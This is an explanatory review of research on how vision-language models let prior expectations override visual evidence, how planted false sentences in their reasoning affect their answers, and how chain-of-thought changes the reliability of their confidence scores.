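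Models gave the usual answer less often when they reasoned longer. Accuracy rose with chain length at first, to about 40% on some of the questions, and then fell, as models with the longest chains replaced the usual answer with other wrong ones. This fall does not show that extra length causes errors, because the models chose how long to reason and may have written most on the questions they found hardest. o3 did not reason at all on 36.1% of the questions.

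### Thinking modes on altered objects

The models in that comparison differ in many ways besides reasoning. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same models. They generated 554 pairs of pictures in which the altered copy has an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Without reasoning, 16 models scored an average of 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%.

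Turning on thinking in four models, a small and a large one from each of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families, raised average accuracy on the altered pictures by 3.8 points on multiple-choice questions and by 4.6 points when the model had to supply the number. The models also gave the usual number less often. In a separate test on all 16 models with thinking off, a simple warning that some images had unrealistic counts raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

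Removing a part misled the models much more often than adding one. They gave the usual number for 64 to 67% of the pictures with parts missing and for 22 to 36% of those with parts added. A missing leg leaves only a gap, which gives a model less to see than a fifth leg does. This may help explain why newer models have so much trouble with the missing spouts and handlebars.

The other comparison comes from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CDH-Bench*, whose 300 pairs include blue bananas and mice hunting cats as well as six-fingered hands. They report three measures besides accuracy:

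- The drop is accuracy on the normal pictures minus accuracy on the altered ones.
- The relative drop is the drop divided by accuracy on the normal pictures.
- The collapse rate is the share of errors on altered pictures in which the model chose the common-sense answer over the other wrong options.

On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 94.7% on the normal pictures and 58.9% on the altered ones. It chose the common-sense answer in 73% of its errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the altered pictures, with 81.7%.

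Chen and colleagues then compared the ordinary and "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL at four sizes. The thinking versions were more accurate on the altered pictures at every size. At eight billion parameters, the collapse rate rose from 78.7% to 89.3%, but this alone does not show that thinking made the model more prone to common-sense errors. Multiplying the collapse rate by the error rate gives the share of all answers that were the common-sense one, which leads to a different conclusion. The table shows percentages of answers on the altered pictures, with four options per question.

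| Model size (billion parameters) | Correct, ordinary | Correct, thinking | Common-sense answer, ordinary | Common-sense answer, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.0 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 34.3 | 47.3 | 55.7 | 44.3 |
| 8 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| 32 | 46.0 | 60.5 | 45.7 | 32.8 |

At three of the model sizes, thinking cut common-sense answers by 10 to 13 percentage points. At eight billion parameters, it barely changed them but removed about half of the other errors, so common-sense answers made up a larger share of the remaining errors. The thinking and non-thinking versions were trained separately, which could account for some of the differences.

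Written reasoning steps can fail to correct the expectation that a hand has five fingers. Asked about a person with five fingers on the left hand and six on the right, the smallest thinking model answered incorrectly. It started to count by naming the thumb, index, middle, ring and pinky fingers. That list gives five for any hand, because the names come from general knowledge, which has no name for a sixth finger.

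Thinking modes reduced the errors in these two studies, while the written justification made Qwen3-VL-8B miss more of the removed parts. Thinking modes produce long chains learned through special training, whereas the justification was brief. The questions also differed. Counting forces the model to go through the parts one by one, but a model asked "Is there a spout visible?" can describe a kettle and answer from the description. Finally, the Qwen3-VL-8B test used only removals, while the other two studies used mostly other kinds of edits. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and no study has varied one while holding the others fixed.

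### Eight answers instead of one

If a model sometimes gets an altered picture right and sometimes wrong, the necessary information must be reaching it at least some of the time. Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, used this idea on the altered pictures from CDH-Bench. They had three models write eight chains for each question, with some randomness, and calculated two quantities for a random selection of k of the eight. One, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k answers is right. The other, prior-lock@k, is the chance that all k give the common-sense answer:

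prior-lock@k = average over all questions of C(p, k) / C(8, k)

Prior-lock is C(p, k)/C(8, k), where p is the number of the eight chains that end in the common-sense answer and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In one picture, a chair floats above a rug, and about seven chains in eight placed it on the floor. With p = 7, prior-lock is 7/8 at k = 1, 35/70 or one half at k = 4, and zero at k = 8, because one of the eight chains gives a different answer.

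Sampling eight answers instead of one raised the chance that at least one was right by 15 to 22 points and lowered prior-lock by 14 to 18 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence and then let expectation overrule it. The direction of these changes doesn't support this conclusion, because pass@k can only rise and prior-lock@k can only fall as k grows. Random guessing among four options would raise pass@k from 25% to 90%. The observed gain is small by comparison, and it means that on many questions the models gave a wrong answer all eight times. The conclusion may hold for the questions they sometimes got right, but the sampling provides little evidence about the rest. Every answer followed a chain of thought, so the test cannot show what reasoning contributed.

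The content of the chains about the floating chair is more informative. In a typical wrong chain, the model described the chair as "resting on its legs atop the patterned rug" and presented this as visual evidence. In the rare correct ones, it noted that the legs did not touch the rug or the floor. The same model wrote both kinds of chain about the same picture, so it could have described the chair correctly in the wrong ones.

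The researchers also looked at Qwen3-VL-8B's most likely answers to 285 of the questions. It got 132 wrong, and in 109 of those its answer was the common-sense option. They asked the 132 again with an instruction to describe exactly what was visible, "even if it is unusual or contradicts common sense", before answering. That corrected 35 of them. They did not repeat the questions the model had got right, so it is unclear whether the new prompt would have made any of those answers wrong.

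### Training on text alone

If the trouble lies in how the language part of the model settles a conflict, training on text might help. Ling and colleagues tested this with a method they call TACT, which uses no pictures at all:

1. They collected common-sense facts, such as the usual colour of a strawberry, and asked the model about each one 30 times without a picture. If it gave the usual answer at least 24 times, they replaced the fact with an unusual one that the model had rarely or never given.
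2. Another model turned each unusual fact into a written scene of 60 to 100 words, with a question. The scene took the place of the picture in the prompt.
3. Qwen3-VL-8B tried the questions, and the researchers kept only those it got wrong. They sampled more chains for these and, if any was right, paired it with a wrong one. If none was, a much larger model wrote the correct chain.
4. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate the correct chains, and then to prefer the correct chain in each pair to the wrong one. They adjusted only the language part and left the visual encoder alone.

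In one of the written scenes, an American football with a blue surface lies on a table, and the question is whether the ball is brown. In the correct chain of thought, the model cites the blue surface and answers no. In the wrong one, it says that leather footballs are usually brown, suggests that the blue might belong to something under the ball, and answers yes. This is the same error as in the floating-chair example, but it cannot come from misperceiving an image because the scene is given only as text.

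The training raised the model's average accuracy on three benchmarks of pictures that defy common sense from 66.8% to 80.4%, and cut the share of common-sense answers from 31.5% to 18.2%. A version of Qwen3-VL four times the size scored 71.3% without the training. The model does not seem to have just learned to pick the odd option, although the right answer in the training scenes was always the unusual one, because its accuracy on the normal pictures from two of the benchmarks changed by no more than 0.3 points.

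These gains are good evidence that part of the problem is how a model weighs evidence against expectation, and that a model can write out its reasoning and still follow the evidence. It is unclear how well the training would work on a picture of a kettle without a spout. The written scenes state the unusual fact outright, so they can teach a model to accept an odd fact it has already noticed, but not to notice a missing part.

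## Experiments that remove the image or plant a false sentence

When a model reports a spout on a kettle that has none, the error may come from how it processes the picture, from the question, or from sentences it has already written. To separate these causes, researchers change one and run the model again. Removing the picture shows how much of an answer can come from the text and the model's prior alone. Keeping the picture but inserting a false sentence into the model's reasoning shows whether the answer follows the picture or the sentence.

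### A grey image in place of the picture

Kancheti and colleagues replaced every picture in their 13 spatial benchmarks with a plain grey image of the same size. Random guessing would score 38.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.6% with the basic prompt and 37.5% when it wrote out its steps. Seven of the eight reasoning models built from it beat chance, scoring between 41% and 45%.

This margin of two to six points is small compared with the gain from real images. GThinker scored 44.2% with grey images and 62.5% with real ones. Part of the margin may come from more frequent guessing, because the scoring gave no credit for saying the image was uninformative.

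A second version of the test removes that problem by adding the option "Cannot determine from the image" to every question and counting it as the correct answer. The table shows how often each model chose that option.

| Model | Chose "cannot determine" (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, basic prompt | 76.41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, written steps | 43.40 |
| VL-Rethinker | 47.73 |
| ThinkLite | 36.00 |
| ViGoRL | 30.95 |
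| Vision-G1 | 25.28 |
| TreeVGR | 11.35 |
| R1-Onevision | 11.22 |
| Vision-R1 | 7.29 |
| GThinker | 5.55 |

Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write out its steps lowered its accuracy by 33 points. With the real pictures, the same request lowered it by only three points, but the model's prior often gives the right answer for those pictures.

One question was where a cave was in relation to some trees. The image was blank, but ViGoRL wrote that "The cave entrance is clearly situated at the bottom of the image", gave coordinates for it, and answered that the cave was below the trees. Caves are usually below trees, so the model presented a common-sense prior as an observation.

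The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because ViGoRL's prompt included instructions to cite coordinates and to pick the most relevant option if the answer was unclear. The prompt for OmniSpatial, one of the 13 benchmarks, also barred every model from replying that it had insufficient information. These instructions probably lowered some of the scores in the table, but they do not explain the whole pattern. R1-Onevision had the same prompt as Qwen2.5-VL-7B with written steps but chose the correct option about a quarter as often, so its training must matter. GThinker did worst of all, even though its prompt included an instruction to verify that the visual cues supported its reasoning.

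### Hiding only the important detail

Jin and colleagues used a less extreme change than a blank image, covering only the critical part of each picture with a mosaic. The reasoning models then wrote more sentences like "Let me double-check the image" and questioned their own logic more often, but they still seldom declined to answer.

The doubts in the models' reasoning therefore had little effect on their final answers. In the false-premise experiment, one model similarly wrote in its chain of thought that there was no licence plate, then gave the plate's position anyway. Jin and colleagues show one exception, OpenAI's o3, which zoomed in on the mosaic, concluded that the detail was missing and declined to answer. They give no refusal rates, so it is unclear how often o3 did this.

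### Images that were never supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that referred to a picture, but did not supply one. The questions covered 20 categories, including medicine, science and everyday scenes. More than 60% of the time on average, the models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without expressing any doubt. With the extra instructions that benchmark evaluations commonly add, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

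The invented details were specific, such as licence plate numbers and nodules in the brain. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing medical image, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. It named diseases much more often than it gave a normal result or no diagnosis. Most people's skin does not have a melanoma, so these answers do not simply reflect what is most common in the world, but they may reflect what is common in pictures that people ask a doctor about.

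Four models then answered questions from six benchmarks with and without the images. Without images, they kept on average 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses. A model that scores 80% with the images would keep 31% of its accuracy just by guessing among four options. Even so, the questions evidently contain many clues. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed, and it beat the leading VLMs and the average radiologist on new questions from the same benchmark.

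Thinking mode raised the accuracy of all four models both with and without the images. Some of the benefit of reasoning on these benchmarks therefore does not depend on the image, so a higher score is weak evidence that a model is using the image better.

The models did worse when they were told that there was no image and that they should guess. When they weren't told, they often described an imaginary picture that supported their answer. Asadi and colleagues think the two prompts put models into different modes of answering, and that the explicit request to guess makes them more cautious.

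A model could also do this when the picture is present, and its output would look the same. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels such cases by comparing the model's responses with and without the image. This test is imperfect because a model that does use the image will often give the same answer it would have given without it. *Mirage Probes* reports that simple probes could recover the labels from the internal activations of two open models, while a classifier using only the text could not.

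### Driving questions without the camera

In driving, a model that answers from prior knowledge instead of the camera image could be dangerous. Xie, Kong and colleagues tested 12 models on 20,498 driving questions with clean camera images, with images degraded in 15 ways (such as by fog or a blocked lens), and with no image (*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, 2025). Scores without an image were comparable to scores with clean images.

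Xie and colleagues attribute much of this to the data and the scoring. In the dataset they started from, about 79% of the answers about what the car would do next were "Going Straight", so a model could score well by always giving that answer. They rebalanced the answers for their own benchmark, but the usual metrics for written answers also give high scores to text that merely sounds right. The models could detect degraded images to some extent, but they reported this only when asked directly.

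The result is different when questions require the image. *Retrieval-Based Interleaved Visual Chain-of-Thought in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (2025) filtered driving-test questions to keep those that need visual reasoning, and found that models could not do well on them without the images. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) can count a correct answer as a failure if the available views do not justify it.

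None of these experiments shows that a model ignores a picture it has. If a model must choose an option and the picture is blank, the prior is its best guide, as it was for the dark photograph of the kitchen. Testing whether a clear picture can override the text requires cases where the two disagree.

### One false sentence at the start of the reasoning

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, created such a disagreement inside the model's own reasoning. They used 3,000 questions, 1,000 each about everyday photographs, charts and mathematics problems printed as page images, and ten open-weight reasoning models. For each question they wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning themselves and let the model continue from there. The sentence was one of three kinds:

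- A true statement about the picture, such as that a tennis player's shorts are black.
- A false one that changes a single fact and implies a particular wrong answer, such as that the shorts are blue.
- A neutral one, "Let me carefully examine the image to answer the question."

The neutral sentence is a control for whether inserting any text into the reasoning disrupts the model, whatever the text says. It barely did, and on the photographs it raised accuracy over all questions from 81.7% to 84.8%, perhaps because it also reminds the model to look.

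Lyu and colleagues scored each model only on questions it got right both with no inserted sentence and with the true one, so a wrong answer after the false sentence cannot mean that the question was too hard. They call a right answer after the false sentence a recovery. They also repeated the test with the image replaced by a written description of the scene, a table of the chart's data or the text of the problem. The table gives percentages averaged over the ten models.

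| | Photographs | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the neutral sentence | 94.3 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Right after the false sentence | 49.8 | 69.1 | 77.6 |
| Gave the wrong answer that the false sentence implied | 46.0 | 19.8 | 14.3 |
| Right after the false sentence, with written evidence | 85.7 | 78.7 | 86.9 |

The last row covers slightly fewer questions because it includes only those each model could answer from either form of evidence. Recovery rates varied widely between models. On photographs, Gemma-4-26B recovered 84% of the time and ERNIE-4.5-VL 16%. Uncertainty about the picture does not explain the failures, because the average recovery rate was only 47.5% even on photographs where a model had given the right answer a probability above 0.99 without the inserted sentence.

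The large gap between photographs and written descriptions agrees with the finding by Barua and colleagues that a passage of text carried more evidence than a clean image. However, the gap is probably somewhat overstated. The descriptions were written without knowledge of the question, so some left out the relevant detail, and the researchers added a clause stating it. In a subset of 500 questions, the gap was 49 points where they had added a clause and 31 points where they had not. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, instead recovered less often from descriptions (52%) than from photographs (59%).

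### Why a wrong colour is harder to catch than a wrong number

Blue shorts are about as common as black ones, so the model can't detect the false sentence from what it knows about tennis players, and only the picture can correct it. In Lyu and colleagues' explanation, recovery rates are higher on charts and mathematics because a false number can clash with the other numbers on the page or lead to an odd result.

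They did not test it by making some of the false colours less plausible, and another difference may matter as much. Charts and printed problems contain mostly digits and words, which models read more reliably than they judge colours and materials. The chart results give this some support. When the question only asked for a value on the chart, so that the false sentence practically gave the answer, models recovered 74.4% of the time. These questions are as short as the colour questions, so the higher recovery on charts does not depend on having several steps in which to notice the error.

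In the kitchen example, the false sentence would be plausible and would also match the model's prior knowledge, so recovery would probably be even lower. The experiment does not test this case because most of the false colours were arbitrary substitutes.

### "Looking at the image"

The wording of the false sentence also mattered. Lyu and colleagues put the words "Looking at the image" in front of the false sentence on half of the questions. Recovery fell by an average of about 12 points on photographs, 8 on charts and 24 on mathematics.

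One mathematics problem is to find x if 2⁸ = 4ˣ, and the false sentence gives the exponent on the left as 10. When the sentence stood alone, MiMo-VL-7B copied 2⁸ from the image and correctly answered 4. When the sentence began "Looking at the image", the model continued with 2¹⁰ and answered 5. A sentence worded as an observation seems to make the model less likely to go back to the image. Reasoning models often write phrases like this themselves, so the phrase is not good evidence that a model has checked the image.

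The researchers also moved the false sentence from the reasoning into the user's message. On photographs, this raised recovery from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL and lowered it from 84% to 37% for Gemma-4-26B. A model may therefore reject a false claim from a user but accept the same claim in its own reasoning, or do the opposite.

Larger models did better, but only gradually. Within the Qwen3.5 family, recovery on photographs was 14% at two billion parameters, 37% at both four and nine billion, and 50% at 35 billion.

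### What happens in the chains that fail

Two language models labelled 3,000 of the chains. Among the chains that ended in the false answer, one labeller found a remark about the conflict with the image in only 2% of cases and the other in 7%. In more than half of the recoveries, the vision-language model used the true fact without mentioning that the first sentence was wrong, so a reader who checks for explicit corrections would miss most recoveries.

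Lyu and colleagues tested whether the failures occur because the false sentence stops the model from attending to the image. In four models, they measured attention to the image over the first 100 tokens after the inserted sentence. They compared chains that recovered with chains that did not, for each model and each kind of question. In nine of the 12 comparisons there was no clear difference. In the other three, attention to the image was about a third higher in the chains that recovered.

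They also measured how much attention two of the models gave the object in question in photographs. In failed chains, MiMo-VL-7B gave the object 3.9 times as much attention per unit of area as the rest of the image, about the same as in successful ones. InternVL3.5-8B gave it 1.5 times as much in failed chains and 3.1 times as much in successful ones, so lower attention to the object may partly explain that model's failures.

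A model can attend to an object without extracting its colour. The researchers trained a probe to read the true attribute from the hidden state at the end of the false sentence. For InternVL3.5-8B, the probe did no better than a formula given only the false attribute, and for MiMo-VL-7B it did about 11 points better. The models may not yet have extracted the contradicting colour by the end of the sentence.

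### Three attempted fixes

Lyu and colleagues tried three ways of making the models check. The first was to strengthen attention to the image while the model wrote, for instance by doubling its weight. On the two models tested, this changed overall recovery by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, as expected if a lack of attention is not the main cause.

The second was to add "Let me check this condition against the image." after the false sentence. This raised recovery on photographs by 2 to 15 points for all ten models, and on charts by as much as 30 points. But it also hurt performance on tasks with several steps. Qwen3.6-35B's recovery on charts fell by 14.5 points, and when the inserted sentence was true, the added check made the model get about a fifth of the chart questions wrong. In one case, the model confirmed the true sentence against the chart and answered "True", although the question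 asked for the difference between two values.

The third was further training. Using 750 of the questions, the researchers trained two models on chains that start with a false sentence, check it against the image and reach the right answer. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models on chains that start with a true sentence. These were the results on other questions, in per cent.

| Recovery after a false sentence | InternVL3.5-8B | MiMo-VL-7B |
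|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.1 | 70.3 |
| Trained on true first sentences | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| Trained on recoveries | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Trained on recoveries, tested with "Looking at the image" | 87.3 | 82.8 |

The models still answered more than 93% of the questions correctly when the first sentence was true, so they had not simply learned to contradict it. The gain also carried over to a wording not used in training. However, every test put one suspect sentence at the beginning, so it is unknown whether the training would help with an error in the middle of a long chain.

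### Planted errors and the model's own

An inserted false sentence differs from a mistake the model makes by itself. When a model wrongly writes that a kettle has a spout, it has usually misperceived the kettle or not looked for a spout. A second look may produce the same mistake, so the model could recover less often than in this experiment, where the models could all see the right answer. But a model's own chain of thought seldom begins with a bare assertion. It may describe the scene first, which gives the model more chances to notice a conflict.

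The experiment also does not show how often models write such sentences. If a model began with a decisive false statement on 5% of the photographs it would otherwise get right (an invented figure) and recovered half the time, its accuracy would fall by 2.5 points, about the size of the losses in many of the benchmark comparisons. A model that rarely made such statements would lose almost nothing.

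The ten models have between 7 and 35 billion parameters in total, and six of them use only three or four billion at a time. The best model recovered from 84% of the false sentences on photographs and nearly all of those on charts and mathematics, so the leading commercial models may do much better than the average of these ten.

### When a false description helps

Experiments with whole captions suggest that a false statement can also do no harm. In *HIVE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models describe each picture several times and used a vote among automatic detectors to sort the captions into faithful and hallucinated ones. They then asked the same yes-or-no question once after a faithful caption and once after a hallucinated one. The table shows how many percentage points higher accuracy was with the hallucinated caption than with the faithful one.

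| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | +2.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Whether a robot can grasp an object | +2.5 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| Whether a skin lesion is malignant | +11.8 | +6.8 | +0.7 | +16.9 |
| Which disease a tomato leaf has | +14.7 | +17.2 | +8.3 | +9.8 |

He and colleagues suggest that when a picture is hard to interpret, a speculative caption gives the model useful hypotheses that a cautious one omits. The large gains are all on specialised images, and the examples raise doubts about whether the helpful captions were really false. In one tomato-leaf case, both captions mentioned darkened edges, but only the "hallucinated" one pointed clearly to late blight, the correct diagnosis. The detectors agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample, so some captions will also be in the wrong group. The table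 compares two kinds of caption, so it does not show that a hallucinated caption is better than none.

Two differences between the experiments probably explain why the effects on everyday photographs were small while the planted-sentence experiment, which drew its photographs from the same dataset, GQA, had a 50% recovery rate. Lyu and colleagues wrote each false sentence to imply a wrong answer, but a hallucinated caption may invent a vase when the question is about a dog. They also used only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so a false sentence could lower the score but not raise it, whereas He and colleagues counted all the questions.

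In *HIVE*, He and colleagues grouped the models' reasoning chains by where the first hallucination, or false statement, occurred. On the skin lesions, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time when its chain had no hallucinations and 13.8 percentage points more often when the first one came near the beginning. The two groups contain different images, so the comparison does not show that the hallucinations helped. The prompts listed in *HIVE* ask for "yes" or "no" first and the step-by-step reasoning afterwards. If the models kept to that order, the statements in the chain came too late to influence the answer.

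## How sure the model is after it has reasoned

A wrong answer about a picture does less harm if the model also reports low confidence in it. Someone who uses a model to check wheelchairs for missing wheels could accept its high-confidence answers and inspect the other wheelchairs in person. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and chain-of-thought reasoning changes how confident it is.

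### Three measures of confidence

The first measure is the probability the model gave the words of its answer, P(answer | image, question), which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If the model wrote a chain of thought first, this probability also depends on the chain.

The second measure comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of the two replies:

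confidence = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

Some researchers ask for a score from 0 to 10 instead.

For the third measure, the model answers the same question K times, with some randomness:

agreement = (number of samples that give the most common answer) ÷ K

Agreement needs only the answers, so it also works for commercial models that do not reveal their probabilities.

### Ranking answers and getting them right

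Suppose a model gets seven out of ten questions right. If the three wrong answers have the lowest confidence, a user who discards the three lowest-confidence answers is left with seven correct ones. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, about 70% of the remaining answers will be right, as before. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but its confidence helps the user identify wrong answers only in the first.

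Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, use the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) to measure how well a model's confidence ranks its answers by correctness. They discard answers from the least confident upwards and plot the error rate among those that remain. The PRR is the area by which this curve falls below the curve for discarding at random, divided by the same area for a perfect ranking. A PRR of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

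Calibration is a separate property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. A model that gives 0.95 to every right answer and 0.90 to every wrong one ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts N answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, where n_b is the number of answers in bin b:

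ECE = sum over bins of (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

### What written steps did to each measure

Welch and colleagues compared direct answers with step-by-step answers in four open-weight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on OK-VQA, the mathematics benchmark MathVista, the vision-only part of the expert-level benchmark MMMU-Pro, and Oxford-IIIT Pet, in which the model names the breed of a cat or dog. The pet photographs served as a control, because reasoning should add little to naming a breed. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with the direct answer first and the step-by-step answer second. Agreement is measured over ten samples.

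| Question set | Accuracy (%) | PRR of answer probability | PRR of asking the model | PRR of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79.3 → 76.2 | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9 → 52.1 | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.1 → 46.0 | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| MathVista | 63.6 → 70.4 | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.473 → 0.557 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

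Across 16 comparisons (four models on four question sets), accuracy rose with written steps in nine, but the answer probability became a worse guide to correctness in all 16. On OK-VQA, the set that depends most on outside knowledge, all four models also lost 3 to 11 points of accuracy.

The effect is larger in the reasoning model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. It got 80.3% of the MathVista questions right, but the PRR of its answer probability was 0.011, so the probability barely indicated which answers were right. The PRR of agreement was 0.767.

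Welch and colleagues conclude that agreement is robust under reasoning. Agreement's PRR did rise for every model on the other three question sets, but it fell for all four models on pet breeds. Some of the gains also started from a very low PRR, such as 0.107 on MMMU-Pro. Comparing the best measure in the table for each condition shows that written steps improved Qwen3-VL-8B's ranking only on MathVista.

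Calibration followed a similar pattern. The answer probability became less well calibrated in 13 of the 16 comparisons. On MathVista, for example, InternVL3-9B's ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200, so the typical gap between its answer probability and its accuracy grew from about 5 points to 20, although its accuracy hardly changed. Agreement became better calibrated in all 16, but Qwen3-VL-8B's agreement on MMMU-Pro still differed from its accuracy by 34 points on average.

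### An answer the chain has already settled

In one of Welch and colleagues' examples, the correct answer is 2 inches, but the model answers 3 inches with or without written steps. They cut the chain of thought off after each token and calculated the probability of "3 inches" at that point. The probability climbed sharply as the chain converged on that answer, and ended higher than when the model answered directly.

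When the model writes its answer, it only has to repeat the chain's conclusion. The answer's probability therefore measures how well it agrees with the chain, and is high whether or not the chain is right. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. If a chain states that a kitchen has an oven, "yes" will be a very probable answer to whether there is one, regardless of whether the model saw the oven in the picture or inferred it from common sense.

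On MathVista, the probability of Qwen3-VL-8B's final answer rose at almost the same rate in chains that ended in a right answer as in chains that ended in a wrong one. An identical boost would leave the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged, so the ranking presumably gets worse because the boost varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as how often the chain mentions the answer. On OK-VQA, more mentions went with higher confidence even among wrong answers. Longer chains went with lower confidence, so length does not explain the link.

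Welch and colleagues then tested the account by changing the chains. They took 3,900 OK-VQA questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B's chain contained its eventual answer, blanked out every mention of it, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. As a control, they blanked out the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The PRR values were:

| | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.498 | 0.522 |
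| With the full chain | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| With the answer blanked out | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| With random tokens blanked out | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, removing mentions of the answer restored more than 90% of the lost ranking quality, which is good evidence for the explanation. On MathVista, it restored only about a fifth. This may be because a line of working such as "180 ÷ 15 =" determines the answer without stating it, but the experiment cannot confirm that.

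In another test, on 200 MathVista questions, the model reasoned and answered again in the same conversation. Once a previous answer was in the context, the model gave its next answer a probability of almost 1. A user therefore learns very little from the probability a model gives after being asked to double-check.

### Asking for a number

A model can rate its own answers far too highly. On DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems with figures, Qwen3-VL-4B gave its answers an average confidence of 0.926 but got 48.6% right. When Xiao, Xu and Gan removed the figures and kept the text, its average confidence was still 0.698 (*VL-Calibration*, 2026).

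The model learned to describe the picture first and reason second, and to give each part its own confidence score. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2ab ÷ (a + b), which is closer to the lower score than an ordinary average is. A score of 0.2 for the description and 1.0 for the reasoning gives 0.33, where an ordinary average would give 0.6. After training, the model's confidence on DynaMath was 0.834 with the pictures and 0.218 without them. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) over 13 benchmarks fell from 0.421 to 0.098.

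Xiao and colleagues also reviewed 1,000 answers by hand and sorted by cause the wrong answers that had an overall confidence above 0.40. The most common cause was visual hallucination, in which the model confidently described something that was absent or that it had misperceived. The others were flawed reasoning and prior expectations that overrode the picture. This suggests that confident errors come mainly from perception, but the categories overlap. If the model expects an oven and then "sees" one that isn't there, the error could count as a hallucination or as reliance on the prior. The 0.40 threshold also includes answers about which the model was only moderately sure.

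The better scores may not come from the model checking its own work. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, hid the whole chain from the models before they gave their confidence scores. Hiding the reasoning should lower confidence, and in the original Qwen3-VL models it did, by 0.04 to 0.08. In the versions trained with VL-Calibration, confidence rose slightly. They also planted a single error in the description, the reasoning or the answer, which lowered confidence by only 0.05 to 0.08 on average, with or without the training. They suggest that a model can become well calibrated by learning how often it succeeds on questions of a given difficulty.

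The tests with planted errors are weaker evidence than those with hidden chains. When the error was in the description or the reasoning, the final answer was still correct, so a model that could see the picture had some reason to remain confident. Most of the benchmarks were also mathematical. Still, the two measures seem to fail in opposite ways, since the answer probability follows the chain too closely and the stated score hardly depends on it.

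### Confidence in the tone of the text

Confident wording is different from any of these measures. One model wrote that a cave was "clearly situated" at the bottom of a blank image, but nobody measured the probability of that answer. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) reports that even the answer probability and the stated score diverge in multimodal models.

Yang and colleagues compared the tone of the model's reasoning with its confidence score. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" appeared in 22.5% of the reasoning chains from the original Qwen3-VL-4B and 57.2% of those from the trained version. The researchers measured the model's confidence just before each phrase and again at the end of the sentence. The original model's confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases. The trained version's confidence stayed within that range in 49.0% of cases, but when it changed, it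 sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A chain that repeatedly expresses doubt can therefore still end in a wrong answer with a high confidence score.

None of these experiments tested whether written steps make a model's wording more assertive. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes dividing the number of hedging words, such as "possibly" and "might", by the length of the text, but it combines this measure with other signals using weights that still need testing.

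### Ten samples, and when they all agree

Suppose a model samples ten chains of thought to count the chairs in a dim photograph of a kitchen, and they end in 4, 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4. Seven of the ten give the most common answer, so agreement is 0.7. The model may have assigned each chain's answer a probability above 0.95, because the reasoning had already arrived at a number by then, so the uncertainty shows up only when the chains are compared.

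This costs more computing. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote about 1,370 tokens of reasoning per MathVista question, so ten samples take nearly 14,000.

Now suppose the kitchen has no oven, but each chain has a 95% chance of reporting an oven because kitchens usually have one. The chance that all ten wrongly answer "yes" is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Comparing the chains reveals uncertainty only when their answers differ, and a model with a strong false expectation gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. This is an inference, because Welch and colleagues did not use images that break expectations. The prior-lock experiment supports it, since the models were wrong in all eight samples on many altered pictures.

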